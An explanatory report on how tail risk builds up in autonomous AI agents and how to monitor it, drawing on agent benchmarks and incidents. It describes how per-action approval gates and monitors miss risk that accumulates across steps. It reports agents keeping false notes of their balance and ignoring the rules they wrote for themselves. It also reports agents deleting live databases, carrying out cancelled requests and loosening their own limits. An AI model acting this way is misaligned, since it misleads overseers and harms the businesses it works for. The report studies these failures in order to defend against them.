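# Detecting the build-up of tail risk in autonomous AI agents before they fail

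## What it means for an agent to build up tail risk

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Today it is usually a large language model with access to software tools. It may order stock for a shop, look after a company's servers or trade shares. After each action, the agent observes a result, such as a price, an error message or a customer's reply, and uses it to choose its next action. The full sequence of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory.

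Tail risk is the risk of rare outcomes that are far worse than the usual ones. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. Describing an agent's tail risk at a given moment requires the idea of exposure, which is what would be lost, given what the agent has done so far, if a specified bad event happened now. The event has to be specified because a shop, for example, has one exposure to a fire and another to the failure of its main supplier. Early detection is possible because exposure exists before the event does. The worst case is ruin, a loss after which the agent cannot continue, such as bankruptcy or the destruction of data that has no copy. An agent can earn back an ordinary loss, even a big one, through later trading, which ruin makes impossible.

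An agent builds up tail risk when its exposure to a rare event grows over many steps while each step looks acceptable. The problem now exists outside laboratories. In September 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026), and agents of various kinds were by then transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and can ask to confirm each transaction. The agent also has a dedicated account, and Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that it cannot trade from any other. The cap and the confirmation apply to single trades, and only the separate account limits total exposure, by keeping the customer's other holdings out of the agent's reach.

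### Three forms of build-up

Leverage is the total size of an agent's positions or commitments divided by its own capital. A household that buys a $400,000 house with $40,000 of savings and a loan for the rest has a leverage of ten, so a 10% fall in the house's price wipes out the savings. A software agent can become leveraged without a bank loan. If an agent with a budget of $50,000 signs year-long server contracts worth $400,000, counting on customers' payments to cover the bills, its leverage is eight. If the payments fall short of the bills by more than an eighth, the budget can't cover the difference.

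Irreversible commitments are actions that are impossible or impractical to undo. A couple planning a wedding pays several modest non-refundable deposits and loses them all if either partner falls ill. An agent short of disk space may delete old backups one at a time. Each deletion is harmless while another copy remains, but once the last backup is gone, a single disk failure destroys the data.

It is harder than it looks to judge whether an action belongs in this class. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact undo: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition, because its readers still know what it said. Restoring an old version of a file can also do damage,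 because it may erase what a colleague has written since. Waghmare and Sufi also gave draft ratings to 536 tools that agents can call, placing 115 in the least reversible of five classes. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were rated less reversible.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if the compensation is prohibitively expensive. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) attaches a budget to undoing an action, and if no acceptable budget guarantees that the action can be undone, the agent can turn to a human before it acts. Exposure can therefore grow while the agent does nothing. For example, ten hotel bookings with free cancellation until midnight become irreversible once that deadline passes.

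Concentration is the degree to which exposure depends on one asset, customer, system or event. An employee who keeps all her savings in her employer's shares can lose her job and her savings in the same bankruptcy. An agent that moves a company's services to the cheapest data centre saves money with each move, but eventually one power cut there can stop the whole business.

### The thirty orders

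For example, an agent starts with 100,000 dollars of its own and may place orders of up to 10,000 dollars each. A person or a program approves every order within that limit. The agent repeatedly buys 10,000 dollars' worth of shares, using its own money for the first ten orders and borrowed money after that. For simplicity, prices stay constant during this time and the loans carry no interest.

| Orders placed | Holdings (dollars) | Debt (dollars) | Leverage | Fall in price that wipes out the capital |
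|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 | None |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 30 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 3 | 33.3% |

The last column is the agent's capital divided by its holdings, or one divided by its leverage. If prices fall by a fraction *f*, the agent loses *f* times its holdings, and it is wiped out when that loss equals its capital. After thirty orders, a fall of one third would cut its holdings from 300,000 dollars to 200,000, which is exactly what it owes, so it would have no capital left. In practice, a lender would demand more cash or sell the shares well before that point, so a smaller fall would be enough to end the run.

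The thirtieth order was the same size as the first and passed the same check, but it added to a position the agent already held. A total loss on the first order alone would have cost a tenth of the agent's capital.

The agent's risk of ruin depends not only on leverage but also on how concentrated its holdings are and whether it can sell them. If the agent has put all thirty orders into one company, bad news about that company is enough to ruin the agent. If it has bought shares in thirty unrelated companies, the collapse of any one costs it 10,000 dollars, and it would be ruined only if most of them fell sharply at once. The agent can reduce a position in shares that trade all day within minutes of a warning, but it can't reduce one that it has agreed to keep for a year.

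### Why approving actions one by one misses the danger

The thirty orders are identical, so any approval rule based on the order alone can block the thirtieth only by also blocking the first. The danger comes from the agent's accumulated holdings, debts, and actions it can no longer reverse. Checking results doesn't help either, because the harmful event has not yet happened and the account still shows no loss on the evening after the thirtieth order.

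Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this as a theorem in *G-CARB*. Suppose two runs look identical to a gate, the program that decides whether the next action may go ahead, but the action is harmful in only one of them because of something earlier that the gate does not observe. If the harmful run occurs with probability *p*, and the gate must keep the overall probability of harm below *α*, it must refuse the harmless action with probability at least 1 − *α*/*p*. For example, if a fifth of runs are harmful and the tolerance is 5%, the gate must refuse at least three quarters of the harmless actions.

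*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows that end in the same action. In one pair, the agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The form holds only aggregate statistics in the harmless version, but in the risky version earlier steps have filled it with customers' identifying details and purchases. A language model that saw only the final action, including its visible content, caught 9% of the violations. When the model first reconstructed the state of the workflow from the earlier steps, it caught 96% and still accepted 94% of the harmless versions. A rule-based check also read the earlier steps, but it did not work out the resulting state and missed 92% of the violations.

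Cong and colleagues wrote the cases so that the last action would look innocent, so the gap is partly a product of the design. For this reason, they also audited a marketing agent working at a real e-commerce company. Over four weeks, it completed 92% of its tasks, and 8% of its workflows ended in a policy violation. Their measure of residual risk, which covers violations that existing controls leave in place, was 61%. Much of the difference between 8% and 61% was harm that had not yet happened, such as a draft campaign that contained restricted information but had not been sent.

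*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. In its tests, a language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised an alarm on 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%. The labels ignored the emails' contents, so some of the "violations" may have been emails that the agent had properly cleaned of confidential material. All of this evidence concerns leaks and policy breaches. It applies to money by analogy, because a debt, like a secret in a draft, is visible in the accumulated state but not in the next action.

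Counting bad steps does not solve the problem, because a run of 100 steps with one disastrous leak has a harmful-step rate of only 1%. Yu and colleagues tested a gate tuned to keep that rate low. At three of four settings, harm occurred in as many runs with the gate as without it, between 13.3% and 22.5%.

Financial regulators faced this problem before language models existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to check each order for errors and, separately, to block orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit "in the aggregate", according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), also calls for finer limits by sector or security where appropriate, which in effect limits concentration.

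The brokerage Knight Capital had no working limit of that kind on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a faulty server received 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them, because Knight had years earlier moved the function that counted the shares already traded. In 45 minutes the firm made over 4 million trades. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning them, and it lost more than $460 million. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. The case shows what happens when no automatic control tracks the total, though it is not an example of sound decisions adding up to an unsound position, because Knight's orders were mistakes from the start.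 Setting a suitable limit is also difficult. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among the failings at firms.

### Blunders and slow losses

Some disasters come from a single bad action, with no build-up. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. A check on that action could in principle have stopped it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes immediate hazards, which do their damage at the current step, from long-horizon risks, such as an agent finding an internal file, moving it to a shared workspace and later creating a public link. The two categories can overlap. Deleting the last backup looks like a single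 bad action, but it is dangerous only because of the deletions before it.

Slow loss through incompetence is also different from tail risk. An agent that buys drinks for two dollars and sells them for one will go broke, as some agents in tests have, but this requires no rare event, and the problem is visible in the falling balance from the first day. Tail risk can grow while the balance rises. Still, the two problems can make each other worse. If the agent with 300,000 dollars of shares wastes 40,000 dollars of its capital on fees and borrows to pay them, its leverage rises from three to five without any new purchases, and a 20% fall in the shares now ruins it.

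### The opposite error

An agent that never buys anything has no exposure, but it is also useless. Similarly, a monitor (a program or model that watches a trajectory as it unfolds and can raise an alarm) will never miss a disaster if it stops every run, but it will be useless too. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the strictest settings stopped almost every run. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives models paired scenarios with the same underlying goal, where only one of the two offers a safe way to reach it, so a model does badly if it always refuses or always goes ahead.

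Every detector trades late warnings against false alarms. Suppose a monitor in the thirty-order example sounds an alarm when leverage reaches 1.5. The alarm comes at the fifteenth order, halfway through the build-up, but it also interrupts every agent that would have stopped safely at twenty orders. An alarm at 2.9 would not interrupt those agents, but it would come only one order before the failure. The lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the failure it warns of, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe trajectories on which the monitor raises an alarm. The lower threshold has the advantage that it gives more time to prevent ruin, which is permanent, while a false alarm is only a nuisance. But someone who has to dismiss hundreds of harmless alarms will probably stop reading them, and the early warnings will then give no protection.

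Catching a build-up in time starts with recording what the agent holds, what it owes and what it can no longer undo at every step. A stress test runs the agent in a harsher scenario than normal to find out what position it builds and whether it survives. A live monitor estimates during a run whether the agent will fail, early enough for someone to act. Counterfactual replay restores a recorded run to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets the run continue, to test whether a suspected step created the danger.

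## How agents have run into ruin in experiments

Several research groups have let language-model agents decide how much to bet, spend or promise, and many of the agents went bankrupt. Some did so after building up exposure, others after slow losses or a single blunder, and a monitor needs different evidence to catch each kind of failure.

### A game the model should refuse to play

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on a simulated slot machine, with $100 to play with. In every round the model could bet or stop. A bet won 30% of the time and paid back three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the most profitable choice was to stop at once. Bets were fixed at $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model chose an amount between $5 and $100. The researchers also tested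 all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the odds. Each model played 50 games with every prompt combination under each betting rule, or 3,200 games in total.

The researchers use "addiction" only as a label for behaviour and do not suggest that a model feels any craving. They turned criteria that clinicians apply to human gamblers into three measures that a program can calculate from the record of a game. All three start from the bet-to-balance ratio, which is the bet divided by the money the model has at the time. This ratio is a kind of leverage, although it cannot exceed one because the model cannot borrow.

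- Betting aggression is the average ratio over all the rounds of a game.
- Loss chasing is the average relative rise in the ratio from a lost round to the next round, with falls counted as zero.
- Extreme betting is the share of rounds in which the bet was at least half the balance.

Suppose a model bets $10 out of $100 and loses, bets $18 out of $90 and loses, bets $36 out of $72 and loses again, and then stops. It bet 10%, 20% and 50% of its balance, so its betting aggression averages about 27%. That ratio rose by 100% after the first loss and by 150% after the second, so its loss chasing averages 125%. One round in three was extreme. Loss chasing can be above zero even when a model only repeats the same bet, because the bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 but about 11% of $90.

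When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their bets, the rates ranged from 5.4% for Gemma-2-9B to 72.3% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.5-Flash at 48.1%. After a single loss, the ratio of bet to balance rose by an average of 58% with self-chosen bets and 10% with fixed ones. It also rose by 28% after a win, so the models were not only trying to recover losses.

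Part of this ruin came from the average loss on every bet. When LLaMA chose its own stakes, it bet about $570 per game in total and lost about $60, close to the 10% that the machine takes. An average loss of $60 would leave $40, but nearly three quarters of the games ended with nothing. If a player had spread the same $570 over one-dollar bets, roughly one game in eight would have ended in ruin. The rest of the damage came from bets that were large compared with the balance. In LLaMA's games, exposure built up because bets tended to take a larger share of the remaining money as losses mounted.

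Gemini often went bankrupt without any build-up. In 320 of its 769 bankrupt games with self-chosen bets, a large first bet ended the game. No early warning based on a trend could have caught these losses, and only a limit on bet size would have helped.

### What the freedom to choose changed

A model that must bet $10 each round needs at least ten losses to go broke, while one that may bet $100 can go broke in one. To remove this difference, Lee and colleagues compared models when they had to bet a fixed amount every round ($10, $30, $50 or $70) and when they could bet any amount up to that figure. Three models played 50 games per setting, with all five additions in the prompt. At every maximum, the average bankruptcy rate across the three models was higher when they could choose their bets, by between 7 and 45 percentage points.

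Some of that gap arose because the GPT models often declined to play when the compulsory bet was high. Gemini is the better test, since it played every game at the $70 maximum under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet the maximum. When it could bet less, its average bet fell from about $65 to $48, but it played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games. The result depends on the prompt, since two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule without the five additions.

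A further experiment on LLaMA added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games with any bet | Average bet | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 61% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Model picks a bet once, up to $70, and keeps it | 87% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Model picks again every round, up to $70 | 97% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 85% |
| Model picks again every round, up to $100 | 96% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 80% |

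The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could change its bet. With a fixed bet, it usually quit after its first loss, but when it could choose a new amount, it bet again after a first loss in every game. The increase therefore reflects both the changing stakes and the much longer play. The result is also a problem for any check that approves bets one by one, because the most bankruptcies occurred under the betting rule with the smallest average bet.

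The finding held only partly in a second game, where the models chose each round between leaving safely and three gambles that lose money on average. In the version for the two open-weight models, one gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest paid nine times the stake one time in ten. Here, letting the models choose how much to bet mostly made games longer and did not sharply raise bankruptcy. The maximum bet had the largest effect. When the models could not choose the amount, bankruptcy rose from 5.8% at a maximum of $10 to 46.5% at $70.

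### Targets that moved

In the investment game, telling models to set a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36% of games. Telling them to maximise reward, without a target, made no difference. Models with targets also chose the riskiest gamble more often, although its expected loss was the same as that of the mildest one.

A target could have worked as a stopping rule, but the models often raised it during play. This happened in nearly half of the games with the target instruction and in 11% to 17% of the others. These rates depend on how targets are counted, because the researchers' program sometimes counted an ordinary remark about reaching a certain balance as a target. When they counted only explicitly stated goals, the rates were 25% to 37% with the instruction and about zero without it. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for $500,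 to have "a substantial buffer for future rounds". Logging each stated target would make such a revision easy to spot before the money is gone.

All six models are small, date from 2024 or 2025, and are far weaker than those companies now use as agents. They were also easy to influence. Telling them outright that the game loses money and that stopping at once is best cut the average gap in bankruptcy rates between fixed and self-chosen betting from 22 to 8 percentage points. With self-chosen bets, Gemma's bankruptcies disappeared and Gemini's fell from 32% to 2%, but LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. The bankruptcy rates are therefore weak evidence of what a current agent would do. The three indicators are more durable, because anyone can calculate them for any agent that has a balance and puts something at risk.

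### Traces inside the model

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of risk inside Gemma and LLaMA, whose internal workings can be inspected. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and tried to predict the size of the next bet from those features. After they corrected for the balance and the round number, the features explained about 17% of the variation in Gemma's bet-to-balance ratio on the slot machine and 11% in LLaMA's. A predictor built on one game failed on the others.

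A monitor already has the record of the game, and for these models a detailed log captured most of what the internal readings offered. On Gemma's slot-machine games, a simple log explained 14% of the variation, and adding the internal readings raised that to about 20%. When added to a fuller log of 65 variables, the same readings contributed about four percentage points in one test and almost nothing in another.

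The researchers also changed the model's internal state directly. They computed the difference between its state when it bet boldly and its state when it bet cautiously. Adding this difference during play made the bets grow, and removing the same component made them shrink. Pushing the state along the direction that best predicted betting did not have this effect, so a signal that gives good warning of risky betting may not be a good one to change to prevent it.

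### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task where betting could in principle be profitable, unlike the slot machine, where the right choice is to leave. Each agent started with the equivalent of £100,000 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds. It could write and run its own prediction software. It had to place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays, but the bet could be as small as a penny. The name refers to the Kelly formula, which uses the odds and the estimated chance of winning to calculate what share of one's money to bet.

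In the main results, which cover five models with five runs each, every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best with a loss of 7.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 11.2%, while Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six ended with nothing. One run of a model like GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000. Grady and colleagues left out three other models, tried in an earlier version, because they struggled to complete the season. The models date from early 2026 and have successors, so GPT-5.4's 7.9% loss is not the limit of what agents can do today. Results from a single season also depend heavily on luck. A person with two years' experience of football models made 5.1% on only 39 bets, and their own model gave a 38% chance of a loss.

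One of the ruined runs was an accident. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the Kelly formula, but its betting program never called the function. The agent then sent about fifty garbled commands in a row, and one malformed call placed about £114,000, or 98% of its money, on the match between Burnley and Luton. Neither the staking code nor the balance, which was above its starting level just before the bet, showed any sign of danger. A limit on the share of the balance staked on any one bet would have blocked this one.

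Another Kimi run overrode its own calculation and deliberately staked everything on its last bet. The other four ruined runs took longer:

- One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent placed thirteen bets on the second matchday that together came to 38% of its money, and never recovered. The average bet was only about 3%, so a check on single bets might well have passed them all. The matches were different, but the same faulty prediction model had picked every bet, which is a form of concentration.
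- A second Gemini agent loosened its rules until it accepted bets that it expected to lose up to 10% on.
- A third bet a flat amount each time, about 4.5% of its starting money. After it had lost half of the money, the same bet was 9% of what remained. The money drained away, but the share at risk in each bet grew as it did so.
- A GLM-5 agent used the Kelly formula with estimates that were worse than the market's, and lasted until matchday 76.

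Agents did not reliably follow the good rules they wrote. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to size bets by the Kelly criterion but never used it when betting, and in nine it had no principled way of setting the stake when it bet. Comparing the stakes an agent placed with those its rule would have given would show whether it followed the rule.

However, football bets and slot machines leave out an important part of the problem, which is that risk can carry over from one day to the next. Each bet settles the same day, and an agent cannot borrow or keep a losing position open, so it can always start the next day with nothing at risk.

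### Three simulated companies

Three experiments give agents management roles in simulated companies, where commitments last longer. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts them in charge of a software business, with control over prices, advertising, research and much else. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has them run a start-up that takes on contracts and assigns eight employees to them. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent finance chief of a consumer lender, in a simulator called EnterpriseArena. In all three, a run ends if cash falls below zero.

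| | CEO-Bench | YC-Bench | EnterpriseArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 500 days | 1 year | 132 months |
| Starting cash | $1 million | $200,000 | $15 million |
| Models tested | 16, three runs each | 12, three runs each | 11, averages of five runs |
| Outcome | 25 of 48 runs went bankrupt | 5 models made a profit on average | 16% of runs survived |
| Comparison | Fixed rules chosen by a search | Always take the best-paid contract | Two finance professionals |

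CEO-Bench tested the newest models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from mid-2026. YC-Bench used models from early 2026, and EnterpriseArena used models from about the same time alongside much older ones such as Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-8B. The survival figure for EnterpriseArena is approximate because Han and colleagues' rates for individual models average about 19%.

### Taking on too much

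YC-Bench contains the clearest case of risk building up. When an employee works on several contracts at once, each gets a fraction of their time, so with seven contracts a four-day job takes four weeks. If the agent misses a deadline, it loses the fee and pays a penalty of 35% of that fee. Each contract may be feasible when the agent accepts it but still help make all of them late.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run it worked out the correct test for whether a contract was feasible and wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. It averaged about seven active contracts and peaked at sixteen. He et al. found that 41% of its failed contracts would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. The instructions were partly responsible, since they told every agent to "run multiple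 tasks concurrently when possible", but the other eleven models had the same instructions and averaged between 1.0 and 2.5 active contracts.

The number of open contracts, the employees' speeds and the deadlines were all visible from the start, so a program could have added up the work the company had promised and compared it with what the staff could deliver. Sonnet's own notes would have been misleading, because they still showed a balance of $152,000 when the real one had fallen below zero.

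CEO-Bench creates a similar danger through timing. Advertising and research cost money immediately, but the customers they bring pay weeks later, if at all. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million midway through its best run and ended with about $33,000. Chen and colleagues do not sort the bankruptcies by cause, and a cash curve alone can't show whether a company overcommitted or had too few customers. The results do show that a high balance is a poor guide to whether a business is safe.

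A simple program without a language model did better than all sixteen, finishing with $15.76 million against $12.63 million for the best run of Claude Fable 5. It kept prices and product tiers fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best, while the agents had no practice runs. The result also depends on the version of the test. In an earlier version, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, Fable 5 finished with $47.15 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million, both ahead of the same program. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs in both versions.

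YC-Bench's comparison program is much cruder. It always takes the highest-paying contract, puts everyone on it and never checks the client's history. About a third of the simulated clients offer contracts that turn out to need at least three times the advertised work. These contracts pay well on paper, so the program has no way to avoid them.

Many of the language models also had little defence against bad clients. He et al. attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to a failure to detect them. This is closer to drain than to build-up, because the agent repeats a losing deal and the evidence accumulates in its own record of failures. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the bad clients by about its 25th turn, wrote down their names, and never went bankrupt. Gemini 3 Flash accepted twelve bad contracts and failed all of them, but it earned enough elsewhere to survive every run.

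### Ruin through inaction

Some agents failed because they did too little. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in two of its three runs of YC-Bench. It noted that it had one month of money left, and for 81 days it neither finished nor cancelled a contract from March. Its exposure hardly grew, but payroll continued while it issued fewer than one command per turn.

More of these failures occurred in EnterpriseArena, where each month the agent can update a company's accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Money raised takes one to six months to arrive, and the economy turns from good to bad after a few years, without warning. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and ran out of cash in every run, after 43 months on average. It examined the company only once, at the start.

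GPT-5.4 started with $15 million in cash, which peaked at about $39 million on average before it ran out. The lending business was exposed to a downturn from the beginning, and the agent never raised a reserve against it. The agent's own actions did not build up this risk. It took on almost no debt and made no large commitments, so a monitor that only looked for risky actions would have found none.

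Caution was less damaging in CEO-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending and waited, and it ended its best run with only about $71,000 of its original $1 million. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all three of their runs, but none finished a run with more than $366,000. These three look safer than Claude Fable 5 if only bankruptcies are counted, since Fable 5 failed in one of its three runs, but it made more than $11 million in its best.

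Holding back can be the right decision when an agent has no advantage. In one KellyBench run, GPT-5.4 found that its predictions were slightly worse than the bookmakers'. It then placed penny bets on 60% of the matchdays, which protected its money but gave up any chance of a large gain. The two human professionals in EnterpriseArena also avoided most risks, but they stayed active. They updated the accounts in 94% of months, raised large sums while conditions were good, and never let cash fall much below $14 million.

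## Recording exposure at every step

An agent's own notes can be badly wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in YC-Bench, its notes still showed a healthy balance. A separate program can instead keep an exposure record, a running account of what the agent has at stake. After every action, the program reads the agent's holdings, debts and commitments from the systems the agent acts on, such as a bank, a broker or a database. *Revisable by Design* similarly separates an agent's beliefs from the state of the world. An agent can return to an earlier belief by deleting part of its notes, but this does not cancel an order it has placed.

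A log of the agent's commands is more reliable than its notes, but it can also mislead. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated shopping, email and payment apps. If a program fails at its third command, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent sees only an error message and often issues them again. The researchers replayed 200 suspected cases, compared copies of the databases from before and after each failure, and confirmed a leftover change in 145. In another 49, the server had received a command to change something, but the copies showed no resulting change.

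After about a quarter of the confirmed failures, the agent did harm, for example by ordering the same product twice. Checking for repeated commands found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm, because some agents instead emptied a shopping cart or bought the wrong thing. A monitor has to compare the database's state with the task to find those errors.

The record should include an action before it takes effect. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a program that reserves the possible loss when an agent asks to act, confirms the entry if the action goes ahead, and releases it if the agent cancels. The agent can't set the amount, so a hijacked agent can't understate the possible loss from a risky action.

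### Leverage and the distance to forced closure

When the program calculates an agent's leverage, it should add the sizes of the long and short positions rather than subtract one from the other. Knight Capital's long positions (stocks it owned) and short positions (stocks it owed) added up to about $6.65 billion, but subtracting one from the other would have left only $0.35 billion.

Leverage does not show how soon a lender will step in. Lenders usually require a borrower's capital to stay above a certain share of its holdings, and they sell the holdings if it falls below. The distance to forced closure is the fall in price that would trigger this sale. If the holdings are worth *H*, the debt is *D* and the required share is *m*, the distance is

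1 − *D* / (*H* × (1 − *m*)).

The table applies this to the agent from the thirty-order example, with a required share of 25%, and shows the effect of five more orders.

| Orders placed | Leverage | Fall that wipes out the capital | Fall that triggers a forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | 3 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 35 | 3.5 | 28.6% | 4.8% |

Between the twentieth and the thirtieth order, leverage rises by half, but the distance to a forced sale shrinks by two thirds. A monitor that tracked only leverage would not show how quickly that distance was shrinking.

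For an agent without a lender, the equivalent is the time until its cash runs out. The agent with a budget of $50,000 and server contracts worth $400,000 a year owes about $33,300 a month. If its customers pay $25,000 a month, its budget will cover the shortfall for six months.

### Commitments that are not yet due

A bank balance leaves out everything the agent has agreed to pay later. Suppose a shop's agent has $20,000 in the bank on the 9th. It owes a supplier $8,000 on the 10th, wages of $7,000 on the 25th and rent of $6,000 on the last day of the month. Without new sales, the shop will be $1,000 short when the rent falls due. The record should therefore include the amount and due date of each commitment, the cost of cancelling it, and the last day the agent can cancel. Some commitments use up resources other than money, such as employees' time, which was the scarce resource in YC-Bench.

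Promises are harder to record because they may exist only in a conversation. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in a simulated office chat. The agent promised a colleague it would do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. Without a policy on cancellations, the models failed to keep between 8% and 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. Some of these failures came from one type of task whose instructions left out the text to be posted. Some models also carried out requests that had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs where the colleague had directly cancelled the request.

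Wei and colleagues then gave the models a list of open promises that named the person owed each one. Three of the four models tested this way carried out cancelled promises more often. The error became rarer only when the list also recorded cancellations, so each entry needs a status as well as a name. When the agents kept such a list themselves, four of five models stopped carrying out cancelled promises.

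Those agents wrote their own lists, but a separate language model could write them instead. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) instructs such a model to keep exact amounts and identifiers and to separate established facts from missing or uncertain ones. The model must also leave it to a later monitor to judge whether the agent broke any rule.

### Concentration

The Herfindahl index measures concentration as the sum of the squared shares. If an agent divides its money equally among ten positions, each share is 0.1, and the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If it puts 70% into one position and 10% into each of three others, the index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. An agent with a single position scores 1. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal positions that would be just as concentrated, which is ten in the first case and about 1.9 in the second, even though the second agent has four positions.

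The index does not measure the size of the exposure. It is already 1 after the first of the thirty orders, when the agent has risked only a tenth of its capital, so a monitor should read it alongside the total exposure.

The index also depends on how one groups the positions. A shop that buys equal amounts from ten suppliers scores 0.10 by supplier, but if all ten ship through the same port, it scores 1 by port. The Gemini agent in KellyBench that placed thirteen bets on one matchday would have scored about 0.08 by match if the bets were equal, but 1 by prediction model, because the same faulty model had picked them all. The program can calculate the index for each grouping that matters, such as customer, supplier, data centre and source of information.

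### Access rights and systems touched

An agent's exposure includes the damage it could do with the access it has gained. For example, an email tool is more dangerous after the agent has opened a customer database. The record should list the agent's passwords and permissions, the systems it has changed and the confidential data it has read. Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* condenses such information into a safety state with three parts.

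Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule based on this idea. Once an agent had read data, the rule treated any action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. In recorded runs of agents under attack, it would have paused all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify. A simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule needed 1,904 approvals and the simpler one 1,895. The stricter rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the simpler one only because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak.

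An agent can also collect data in small pieces, so a limit on each query would not stop it. *FactGate* (2026) keeps a running total for the whole task and counts each fact once. In its example, a query returns two columns for the three products in one department, six values in total. If the agent requests the same values again in two smaller queries, the total for returned values does not change. FactGate separately counts the facts behind the answer, because seeing which products came back reveals their department even if that column is hidden.

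### What the agent can still undo

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
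| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or the remedy costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Programmers normally use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, but it can still be irreversible. In the record, the word should have the narrower meaning given in the table.

An action's reversibility class often depends on the circumstances. Deleting a database may be reversible if the agent can restore a complete backup. If the latest backup is from yesterday, today's work is lost, and without any backup the deletion is irreversible. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the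 data. Before the agent deletes anything, the record should therefore show whether a backup exists and when someone last tested it.

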